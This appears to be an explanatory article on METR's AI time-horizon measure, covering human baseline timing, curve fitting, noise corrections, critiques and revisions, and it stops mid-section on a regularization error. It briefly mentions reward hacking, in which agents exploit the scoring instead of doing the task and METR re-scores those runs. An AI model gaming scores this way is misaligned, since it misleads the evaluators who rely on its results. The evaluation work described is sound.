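# METR's AI Time Horizons: How They Are Measured, Revised and Disputed

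## What a time horizon is

A time horizon is a measure of what an AI system can do, in units of human working time. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since estimated horizons for more than thirty language models, mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It plots each model's horizon against the model's release date. No other data on the AI boom has caught the public's attention to the same degree, according to The Indian Express, in *How do you measure an AI boom?*

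*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the subject, defines a model's X% time horizon as the length of the tasks that it completes about X% of the time. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, not the time the AI takes. The horizon is a prediction from a curve that METR fits to the model's results on tasks of every length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, so the model may never have attempted a task of exactly that length. METR also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve, which is several times shorter.

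METR began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to set it up. According to The Indian Express, it has about 30 people and aims to provide credible outside evaluations of the leading models, so that the public and policymakers can follow the pace of progress. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project. The major AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing their models.

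Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score. Kwa and colleagues complained that many benchmarks consist of artificial problems with little economic value. They added that some benchmark makers keep only the questions that the best models of the day get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. Their examples are HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. Their complaint most relevant to the time horizon is that benchmarks saturate. Models reach the top of one, someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but could not have guessed that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. No single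 benchmark had questions both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs in 2025.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, which lets it put tasks from different benchmarks and models from different years on one axis. This assumes that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute, whichever benchmark it comes from. The assumption is rough, and Kwa and colleagues themselves found that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI models. They still wanted a measure that could track and forecast capabilities over many years, partly for safety reasons. Many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to what their models can do, and METR is concerned about systems that could help develop weapons of mass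 destruction or replicate themselves outside human control.

A time horizon has no maximum value, but a set of tasks can become too short to measure it as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR has had to keep adding longer ones.

The idea of rating AI by human time predates METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues credit it to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo on AGI (artificial general intelligence). Ngo's "one-month AGI" is a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours, about 167, for the task. He argued that such a system would necessarily exceed people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues also cite similar concepts in two 2020 reports, one by Joseph Carlsmith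 on how much computing power would match the human brain and one by Ajeya Cotra on AI timelines. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. METR's horizon is much narrower than Ngo's AGI. It covers only software and research tasks, and it requires success half the time rather than better performance than most experts. Kwa and colleagues say that a model with a one-month horizon on their tasks would not necessarily be a one-month AGI.

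### From human times to a horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. METR calls these timed attempts baselines and the people who make them baseliners. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

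Next, METR runs AI agents on the same tasks. A language model only produces text, so METR combines it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current estimates, describes the process. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times, independently, on each task in a larger test set, for roughly a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rather than doing the task as intended, and re-score runs where they find it. The whole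 process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

METR counts each run as either a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts any lower score as a failure.

METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date, and its slope gave a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

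The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 varied software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven difficult machine-learning research problems, each eight hours long. METR wrote the remaining 66, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), for the paper. These are single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, short enough to measure models from before 2023. A program scores every task.

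| Task length | Task family | What the task is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | find_shell_script | Pick the shell script from four file names: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md |
| 1 minute | wikipedia_research | Find simple facts on Wikipedia and answer straightforward questions correctly |
| 9 minutes | oxdna_simple | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation that uses the oxDNA package |
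| 56 minutes | munge_data | Write a Python script that converts JSON data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files |
| 8 hours | cuda_backtesting | Speed up a Python tool for backtesting trades by writing custom CUDA kernels (programs for graphics chips), aiming for a thirtyfold gain with nothing broken |

METR describes tasks of less than a minute as measuring the knowledge a professional programmer has. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. The shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks are valuable projects in themselves. GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes therefore describe rather different activities, the first quiz questions and the second small pieces of paid work. The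 only link between them is that both are measured by how long the tasks take people.

### What the number does not mean

Many people have read more into the chart than METR claims. Second Thoughts complained that people were treating the 2025 paper as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that some of it made sense but warned that an intriguing graph need not mean much. The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people read too much into the graph in several ways. METR answers the most common misreadings on its time-horizon page.

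A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI agent can work unattended. The agent's own working time is not part of the measurement. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and they need to look up fewer things. METR does not report exact times for the agents because these vary greatly with the setup and the company serving the model.

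By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Many short tasks joined together don't count as a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words of text for specific details doesn't count either, because many people, or many copies of a model, could easily divide the work and do it in parallel.

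"Half the time" is also ambiguous. A two-hour horizon could mean that a model reliably solves half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. METR says the truth is somewhere in between, and gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimates at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When such a model fails, a user can expect a second attempt to help on some tasks and waste money on others.

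A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work being measured. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with different absolute values, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on METR's suite is therefore not enough to infer how a model would do on, say, two hours of legal research.

The hours in a time horizon are those a newcomer would need. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, so that people and agents start with the same information, whereas most professionals draw on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code they work on. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. An insider can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, outside contractors took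 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it.

An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. Apart from the limits of domain and context, METR points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

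The chart also omits some of the strongest models. METR has limited capacity, prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, and can take a long time to publish results after a model comes out. At the start of September 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon.

### Releases so far

A horizon needs a date beside it, because METR has revised its suite and its calculations several times. METR's explanation of "half the time" gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives it three hours, presumably because Lee wrote in April 2026, after METR had re-estimated horizons on a larger suite. That suite, TH1.1, dates from January 2026. METR recomputed the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on it, and the new values generally fell within the confidence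 intervals of the old ones (METR, 2026). The most recent revision, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

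| Date | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | First version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues | Introduced the measure, on the TH1 suite of 170 tasks |
| 29 January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved the evaluations to new software |
| 3 March 2026 | Correction | Fixed a mistake in the regularization, a penalty term in the curve fit, that had affected METR's measurements |
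| 8 May 2026 | Warning on the time-horizon page | Added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite |
| 20 November 2026 | Update by Kinniment and colleagues | Added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgment |

Measured time horizons have grown from seconds to hours. In Lee's list, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, from March 2023, had one of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

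The latest frontier time horizon is about one human work week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for this value and for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, but gives no number of hours or uncertainty interval. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so a work week would be about 39 hours if it counts weeks the same way. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new task suite are mostly estimates, so Astra's value depends largely on how long METR thinks the tasks would take people and is based on far fewer timed attempts than the 2025 figures were.

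## How long the tasks take people

METR measures every model against human working times, so any error in those times carries over to the horizons. If METR had recorded every task as taking people twice as long as it does, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines for the original suite, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They had baselines for 148 of 169 tasks (elsewhere they count 170). The other 21 came from HCAST, and METR's researchers estimated their lengths from similar tasks and from test runs that did not follow strict baseline conditions. People had completed every task at least once, but METR left those early attempts out of its figures because many were by its own staff or used a different method.

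The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents and tried to reach the same score an agent needed to pass the task. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it threw out attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools.

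METR described baseliners' pay in a separate paper on HCAST. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in the AI publication Transformer, quotes it as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Baseliners who completed a task earned a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest to finish also earned their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. If a task took baseliners two hours on average, someone on $80 an hour would earn an extra $80 for completing it and another $160 for finishing fastest.

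The other two groups of tasks had their own rules.

| Source | Who did the timed work | What they had to do | Length METR uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Outside contractors | Reach a target score, quickly | Geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench | Contractors from the same pool | Get the best score they could in 8 hours | 8 hours for every task |
| SWAA | METR employees | Answer a single question in a web app | Geometric mean of the successful times |

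RE-Bench baseliners all had eight hours, so they differed in score rather than time. To pass, a model has to match the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. These baseliners could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be too high, which would make the tasks harder for a model to pass.

METR timed people on SWAA with a web app because its usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds. The app started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person answered. Baseliners had one try at each multiple-choice question, so that they could not keep guessing until they got it right, but could retry the fill-in-the-blank questions. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in-the-blank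 question. It dropped five of its 71 draft questions because more than one baseliner got them wrong.

### Counting only the successes

METR combines several people's times into one length with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root. If three people need one, two and eight hours, their ordinary average is 3 hours 40 minutes, but their geometric mean is about 2 hours 30 minutes because the slowest person has less influence on it. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average.

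The geometric mean covers only successful attempts, and many attempts failed. Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA questions, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. (In an appendix on HCAST, Kwa and colleagues give the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts, so the success rate was somewhere between 51% and 62%.)

METR dropped the failures partly because they are hard to use. If someone gives up after three hours, METR learns only that the task would have taken that person longer than three hours, if they could do it at all. To use that, METR would have to work out how the chance of success rises with time on each task, which would take many more baselines. METR also wanted to exclude failures that had nothing to do with the difficulties a model would face. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps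 because they got bored or were interrupted. The pay contributed to this, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly, or giving up, and moving on to a more promising task.

Counting only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours and two others give up after six. METR would record a length of just under three hours, although a typical member of the group needs longer. Recording too short a length biases the horizons of models that complete the task downwards. The bias is greatest on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. Newer models' horizons depend more on those tasks, which is why Kwa and colleagues think they may be underestimating the pace of progress.

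Kwa and colleagues also measured the baseliners' horizon, using the same method as for the models. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so one would expect a horizon of about eight hours, but it was around 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues say that, taken literally, this would mean the best models would overtake skilled professionals in under seven months, although the 110 minutes they report for o3 is already longer than 1.5 hours.

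METR argues that the figure is artificially low because many of the human failures came from the way it paid people. This is plausible, since the contractors had a reason to quit. But METR did not test the explanation by paying another group differently, and pay does not explain the failures of people who lacked the expertise. A suite that spans three professions will contain tasks that a good engineer from one of them can't do. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR still listed accounting for the baseliners' failures among the reasonable changes it had not been able to make. For now, a two-hour task is one that took two hours for the people who completed it, and other skilled professionals might not finish it in that time.

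### Whose time it is

The success rule makes tasks look too short, but baseliners are unfamiliar with the work, which makes tasks look too long. Kwa and colleagues measured this second effect on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The people who maintain the code had recorded how long they took to fix each issue. METR then gave the issues to outside contractors and to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The maintainers scored the results as they would pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small corrections before merging, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

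METR split one issue into two because it contained two unrelated jobs, which brought the total to six. METR has both a maintainer's and a contractor's time for four of the six.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 times | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 times | 0.25 |
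| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slight variant | 14 times | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 times | 0.75 |

Issue 11 was the easiest for the maintainers, who took less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten Python files. A contractor took 93 minutes, and the models failed in all of about 30 runs. The model o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually have succeeded at a five-minute task and failed at a 93-minute one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well and the maintainers' times did not.

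The contractors and the models still struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools and had to ask, for example, what DVC (a data versioning tool) was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. The match between contractors' times and models' results could therefore be partly a coincidence, and with so few issues it is weak evidence either way.

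The test fits METR's advice to read the hours in a horizon as the time a newcomer would need. The 5- to 18-fold gap does not apply directly to METR's suite, because its tasks are self-contained, while the issues in the test came from the middle of a working project. But some of the gap remains. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (routing network traffic from one address to another).

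Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the recorded times. On its time-horizon page, METR still says that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the baseliners lacked context.

### Noise in the lengths

People with the same background take very different amounts of time to complete the same task. In its March 2026 post, METR estimated this variation using tasks that several people had completed. It assumed that each task has a true length and that each person's time is this length multiplied by a random factor. It concluded that 80% of individual times, or baselines, fall within a factor of about three of the true length. If a task's true length is an hour, a single baseline would therefore usually be between 20 minutes and three hours.

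METR also checked estimates that its staff had written down before anyone was timed on the tasks. About 80% of these estimates fall within four times the true length. METR also has to estimate lengths for tasks that nobody managed to finish. Those estimates could be worse, and nobody can check them. This matters most for the newest suite, where most lengths are estimates.

Averaging several baselines gives a more precise task length. In METR's model, the logarithm of a single baseline has a standard deviation of 0.78, which falls to 0.78 divided by the square root of n for the mean of n baselines. With three successful baselines, 80% of lengths would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true value. For an estimate, the standard deviation is 1.05, and there are no repeated values to average.

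Overestimates and underestimates of task length don't cancel out at the top of the suite. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones that METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. If a task really takes people six hours and METR records it as 15, a model that completes it gets credit for a 15-hour task. This inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models, whose results depend most on the longest tasks. Underestimated tasks lower the 80% horizon, which is more sensitive to them than the 50% horizon is. If METR records an eight-hour task as one hour, a model that fails it appears unreliable on short work.

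The simpler of the two corrections METR tried was to cap task lengths at eight hours and fit the curves again. METR chose eight hours because it has good reason to think that several tasks are at least that long. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, with smaller changes for older models and for 80% horizons.

Any method that shortens tasks will shorten horizons, so some reduction was inevitable. METR notes that some models still had horizons above eight hours, and concludes that extreme overestimates of the longest tasks do not explain the high values. But with task lengths capped at eight hours, a horizon above eight is an extrapolation, because the curve reaches 50% at a length longer than any task in the suite. The cap also would not correct a two-hour task that METR had recorded as six hours.

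METR's other correction, a statistical technique known as SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), works on all the HCAST and RE-Bench lengths. Nobody can take the noise out of the data directly, so METR adds more, sees what happens to the horizon, and projects the pattern backwards. The steps are:

1. Treat the noise already in the lengths as one dose. Its size depends on how METR got the length, so a task with one baseline gets more noise than a task with four, and an estimated task gets the most. The SWAA questions get none.
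2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, where λ = 1 means a second dose as large as the first. Multiply every length by a random factor of the appropriate size. Do this 200 times to produce 200 noisier versions of the suite.
3. Fit the model's horizon on each version, and repeat for other values of λ.
4. Fit the curve *horizon with extra noise ÷ original horizon = exp(b × λ)* to the results, where b measures how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases.
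5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the original dose. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−b).

The correction cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model on the chart at the time, by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That corresponds to a b of about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would lengthen the model's horizon by a little over half on average. METR repeated the correction with several other shapes of curve and got between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, a much narrower range than before the correction. Across the methods that let the curve's steepness vary from model to model, with or without the publicly available tasks, the reduction was roughly 25 to 40%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. It raised 80% horizons fairly consistently,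 by 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These corrected values are very uncertain. When METR added one extra dose of noise to the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% range of results ran from no change to an increase of 150%, and the correction extrapolates that pattern to a region with no data. METR guesses that the 50% horizons of frontier models should be cut by about 30% to correct for noise, but it can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. The corrected value for Claude Opus 4.6 is well inside the wide confidence interval METR had already given.

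Both corrections deal with random error. If all the baseliners were slow for the same reason, their times would agree with one another, so METR's estimate of the noise would not reveal the problem.

### The objection to the baseliners

Witkin argues that the baseliners do share such problems, so nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. According to the essay, METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts at the HCAST tasks, about four each. Witkin calculates that METR had around three successful baselines per task, many of them by the same people, and says that one cannot generalize from such a group to software engineers, let alone to "humans".

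The sample is small, and METR's own estimate of the noise confirms that three people per task leave a lot of uncertainty about any one task's length. Witkin says it is impossible to calculate proper confidence intervals for the baselines, because the sample is biased and the attempts are not independent. For example, if a slow worker does four tasks, all four look too long. METR's estimate assumes independence, so it could miss some of this error.

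Witkin's main criticism, however, is that the lengths are too long, which a small sample does not by itself cause. The essay attributes this to pay and expertise.

METR paid people by the hour and gave bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that because only the fastest person got a bonus, the typical baseliner would still have earned more by taking longer. That is true for someone with only one task to do. In the earlier example of a two-hour task at $80 an hour, with three equally good baseliners, the chance of the $160 speed bonus is worth about $53 to each of them, while taking an extra hour earns $80. But someone who finishes early can start another task at the same hourly rate, with a new chance of bonuses, so taking longer earns more only if no other work is available. Kwa and colleagues saw contractors who appeared to give up early to get to better-paying tasks. This evidence comes from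 people who failed, so it doesn't prove that the successful ones hurried, but it makes it hard to say that the pay scheme as a whole lengthened the times.

Witkin's point about expertise is stronger. METR's HCAST paper acknowledges that baseliners sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise, and that they had little or no prior experience with them. Witkin combines this with the recordings and the pull-request test to argue that a task METR counts as five hours might take an engineer with more relevant expertise only one. The five-hour figure would then badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace that engineer.

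METR largely agrees about the facts, and the disagreement is about what the number is for. Contractors are a reasonable choice for ranking tasks by how difficult they are for somebody who starts with only the instructions, as the agents do. But using contractors' times overstates how much of an experienced employee's day an AI could take over, and Witkin is right that the phrase "how long tasks take humans" suggests that this is what the number measures.

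Recruiting through METR's networks probably doesn't add to the overestimate. Kwa and colleagues believe the people recruited this way are better engineers than average. If so, they will have finished the tasks sooner than a random sample would have, which makes the models' horizons shorter.

Many defenders of the graph reply that the exact lengths don't matter, because multiplying them all by the same factor would move the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. Very short tasks can't get much shorter, but specialists might finish long ones much faster. Using their times would then compress the range of task lengths and make progress look slower. If the range shrank by a fifth on a logarithmic scale, a doubling time of seven months would become almost nine.

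The few relevant timings suggest the opposite. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Its annotators had already estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. The pull-request test showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 14 to 18.6 times on the five-minute issues and about 5.5 times on the 20-minute one, although the contractor's work on the 20-minute issue was not good enough to merge. Learning an unfamiliar codebase seems to add proportionally more time to short tasks than to long ones. If so, using insiders' times would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

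This evidence is about familiarity with a codebase, but Witkin is also concerned with specialist skill. None of the contractors in these two tests spent more than three hours on a task, so the results don't show what would happen on tasks of eight hours or more, where the horizons of current models lie. Kwa and colleagues recomputed their results using only the fastest baseline for each task, only the slowest, and only the baseliners whose ability they were most confident in, and the results largely held. But all of those people came from the same pool, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster a specialist would have been on the longest tasks.

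## Fitting the success curve

Once every task has a length, METR fits a curve and reads the model's horizon from it. The choice of curve makes little difference for most models, but it can change the result by several hours for the strongest ones, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

### Passes and failures

METR uses a pass mark based on human performance to turn graded scores into passes and failures, so an agent that falls just short of the mark gets the same result as one that achieves nothing. This loses information, mostly about long tasks, which are more likely to have graded scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 4% of its RE-Bench runs and o3 passed 40%, but these rates don't show how close the failed runs came to passing.

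Kwa and colleagues also tried using the graded scores directly. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, about as long as the 110 minutes that the standard method gives o3, a stronger model. They thought graded scores captured more of the signal from RE-Bench but overstated the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance half the time. Graded scores probably also make progress look too fast, since they mostly help on the long tasks where only newer models have any success.

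### The formula

METR predicts an agent's chance of success on a task, p, with this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- t is the task's length.
- h is the agent's 50% horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

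When a task is exactly as long as the agent's horizon, log h − log t is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon.

The formula is easier to use as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These odds equal (h ÷ t)^β. For example, suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86. On a 15-minute task, h ÷ t is 4, so the odds are 4^0.86, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a 77% chance of success. The table also shows an agent with the same horizon and a steeper slope of 1.5.

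| Task length | h ÷ t | Odds of success, β = 0.86 | Chance of success, β = 0.86 | Chance of success, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1,200 | 445 to 1 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 minute | 60 | 34 to 1 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 89% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | even | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1/4 | 1 to 3.3 | 23% | 11% |
| 8 hours | 1/8 | 1 to 6 | 14% | 4% |

The first agent fails about twice as often as the second on 15-minute tasks, although their 50% horizons are the same. The 80% horizon is 12 minutes for the first agent and 24 minutes for the second.

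The formula assumes that only the ratio between the horizon and the task length matters. Each doubling of task length divides the first agent's odds by 1.8, whether the task goes from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten. There is some evidence for this. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the average success rate of all their models against the logarithm of task length, a straight line explained about 80% of the variation. Fithian drops the assumption in a later reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

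Kwa and colleagues call the fit for individual models fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the SWAA questions and the HCAST tasks. METR aimed for SWAA questions that take 2 to 15 seconds, and HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes, so the suite has few tasks of intermediate length. The version of GPT-3.5 that METR tested passed 95% of its SWAA runs and 1% of its HCAST runs. Its horizon of about 30 seconds falls in this gap and therefore depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

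### Choosing h and β

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. In practice, it finds the values that give the highest weighted log-likelihood, which is this sum over all tasks:

Σ w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

S is the fraction of runs the agent passed on a task, p is the chance of success that the formula predicts, and w is the task's weight. Each term is zero or negative, and for a given S it is closest to zero when p equals S. Suppose an agent passes six of its eight runs on a 15-minute task, so S is 0.75. Before weighting, a curve that predicts 77% contributes −0.56 to the sum, while one that predicts 30% contributes −0.99. The first curve fits this task better, but it might fit other tasks worse.

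The weights prevent groups of similar tasks from having too much influence. One HCAST family, for example, consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that can make one can probably make the others, so ten crossword tasks provide much less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.

In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family has a weight of 4. This weighting is a compromise between treating all tasks equally, which would give the family a weight of 16, and treating all families equally, which would give it 1. TH1.1 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and the largest family has 20 tasks. In its March 2026 post, METR found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

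METR fits each agent's curve using only that agent's runs, so adding a model to the chart doesn't change the horizons of those already on it.

### Comparison with item response theory

Kwa and colleagues adapted their method from item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical techniques for predicting whether a person will answer a test question correctly. A standard version of IRT uses a similar formula:

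p = σ(β × (ability − difficulty))

In item response theory (IRT), the statistician estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly, so the difficulties don't need to be known in advance. Each question has its own slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

METR's method sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time people take, instead of estimating it along with the agent's ability. It also fits a slope for each agent instead of each task.

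METR's method gives ability directly in hours. Item response theory (IRT) would give each model an abstract score that METR would have to convert into a time. Adding other models can also change a model's IRT score, because their results affect the estimated difficulty of the tasks. METR's method also needs far fewer fitted numbers. With 12 models and 170 tasks, its formula has 24, while the IRT formula has about 350, made up of 12 abilities, 170 difficulties and 170 slopes.

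METR gives up IRT's tools for designing tests, such as calculations of how much each task reveals about agents of a given ability. Kwa and colleagues suggest that future work could use these tools to measure models with fewer tasks.

A more important loss is that METR's formula cannot account for a task being harder for AI than its length suggests. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success rate on each task with the rate its curve predicted. The differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Two of the hardest tasks for their length were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", which require an agent to guess a hidden function when each test of it uses substantial resources. IRT would use the failures to estimate that these tasks are difficult, whereas METR's formula treats them like any other tasks of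 the same length.

If METR switched to IRT and estimated difficulty entirely from the models' results, its scores would lose the connection to human time that makes them easy to understand. It could instead start from human time and let a task's difficulty for AI differ from it. METR's March 2026 post lists this, along with giving each task its own slope, among the reasonable changes that were not feasible to make for the post.

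Neither METR's formula nor the standard version of IRT above accounts for lucky guesses, although some SWAA questions are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. A more elaborate version of IRT adds a parameter for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say that leaving it out affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software did not maximize the log-likelihood alone. It maximized this:

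C × log-likelihood − β²

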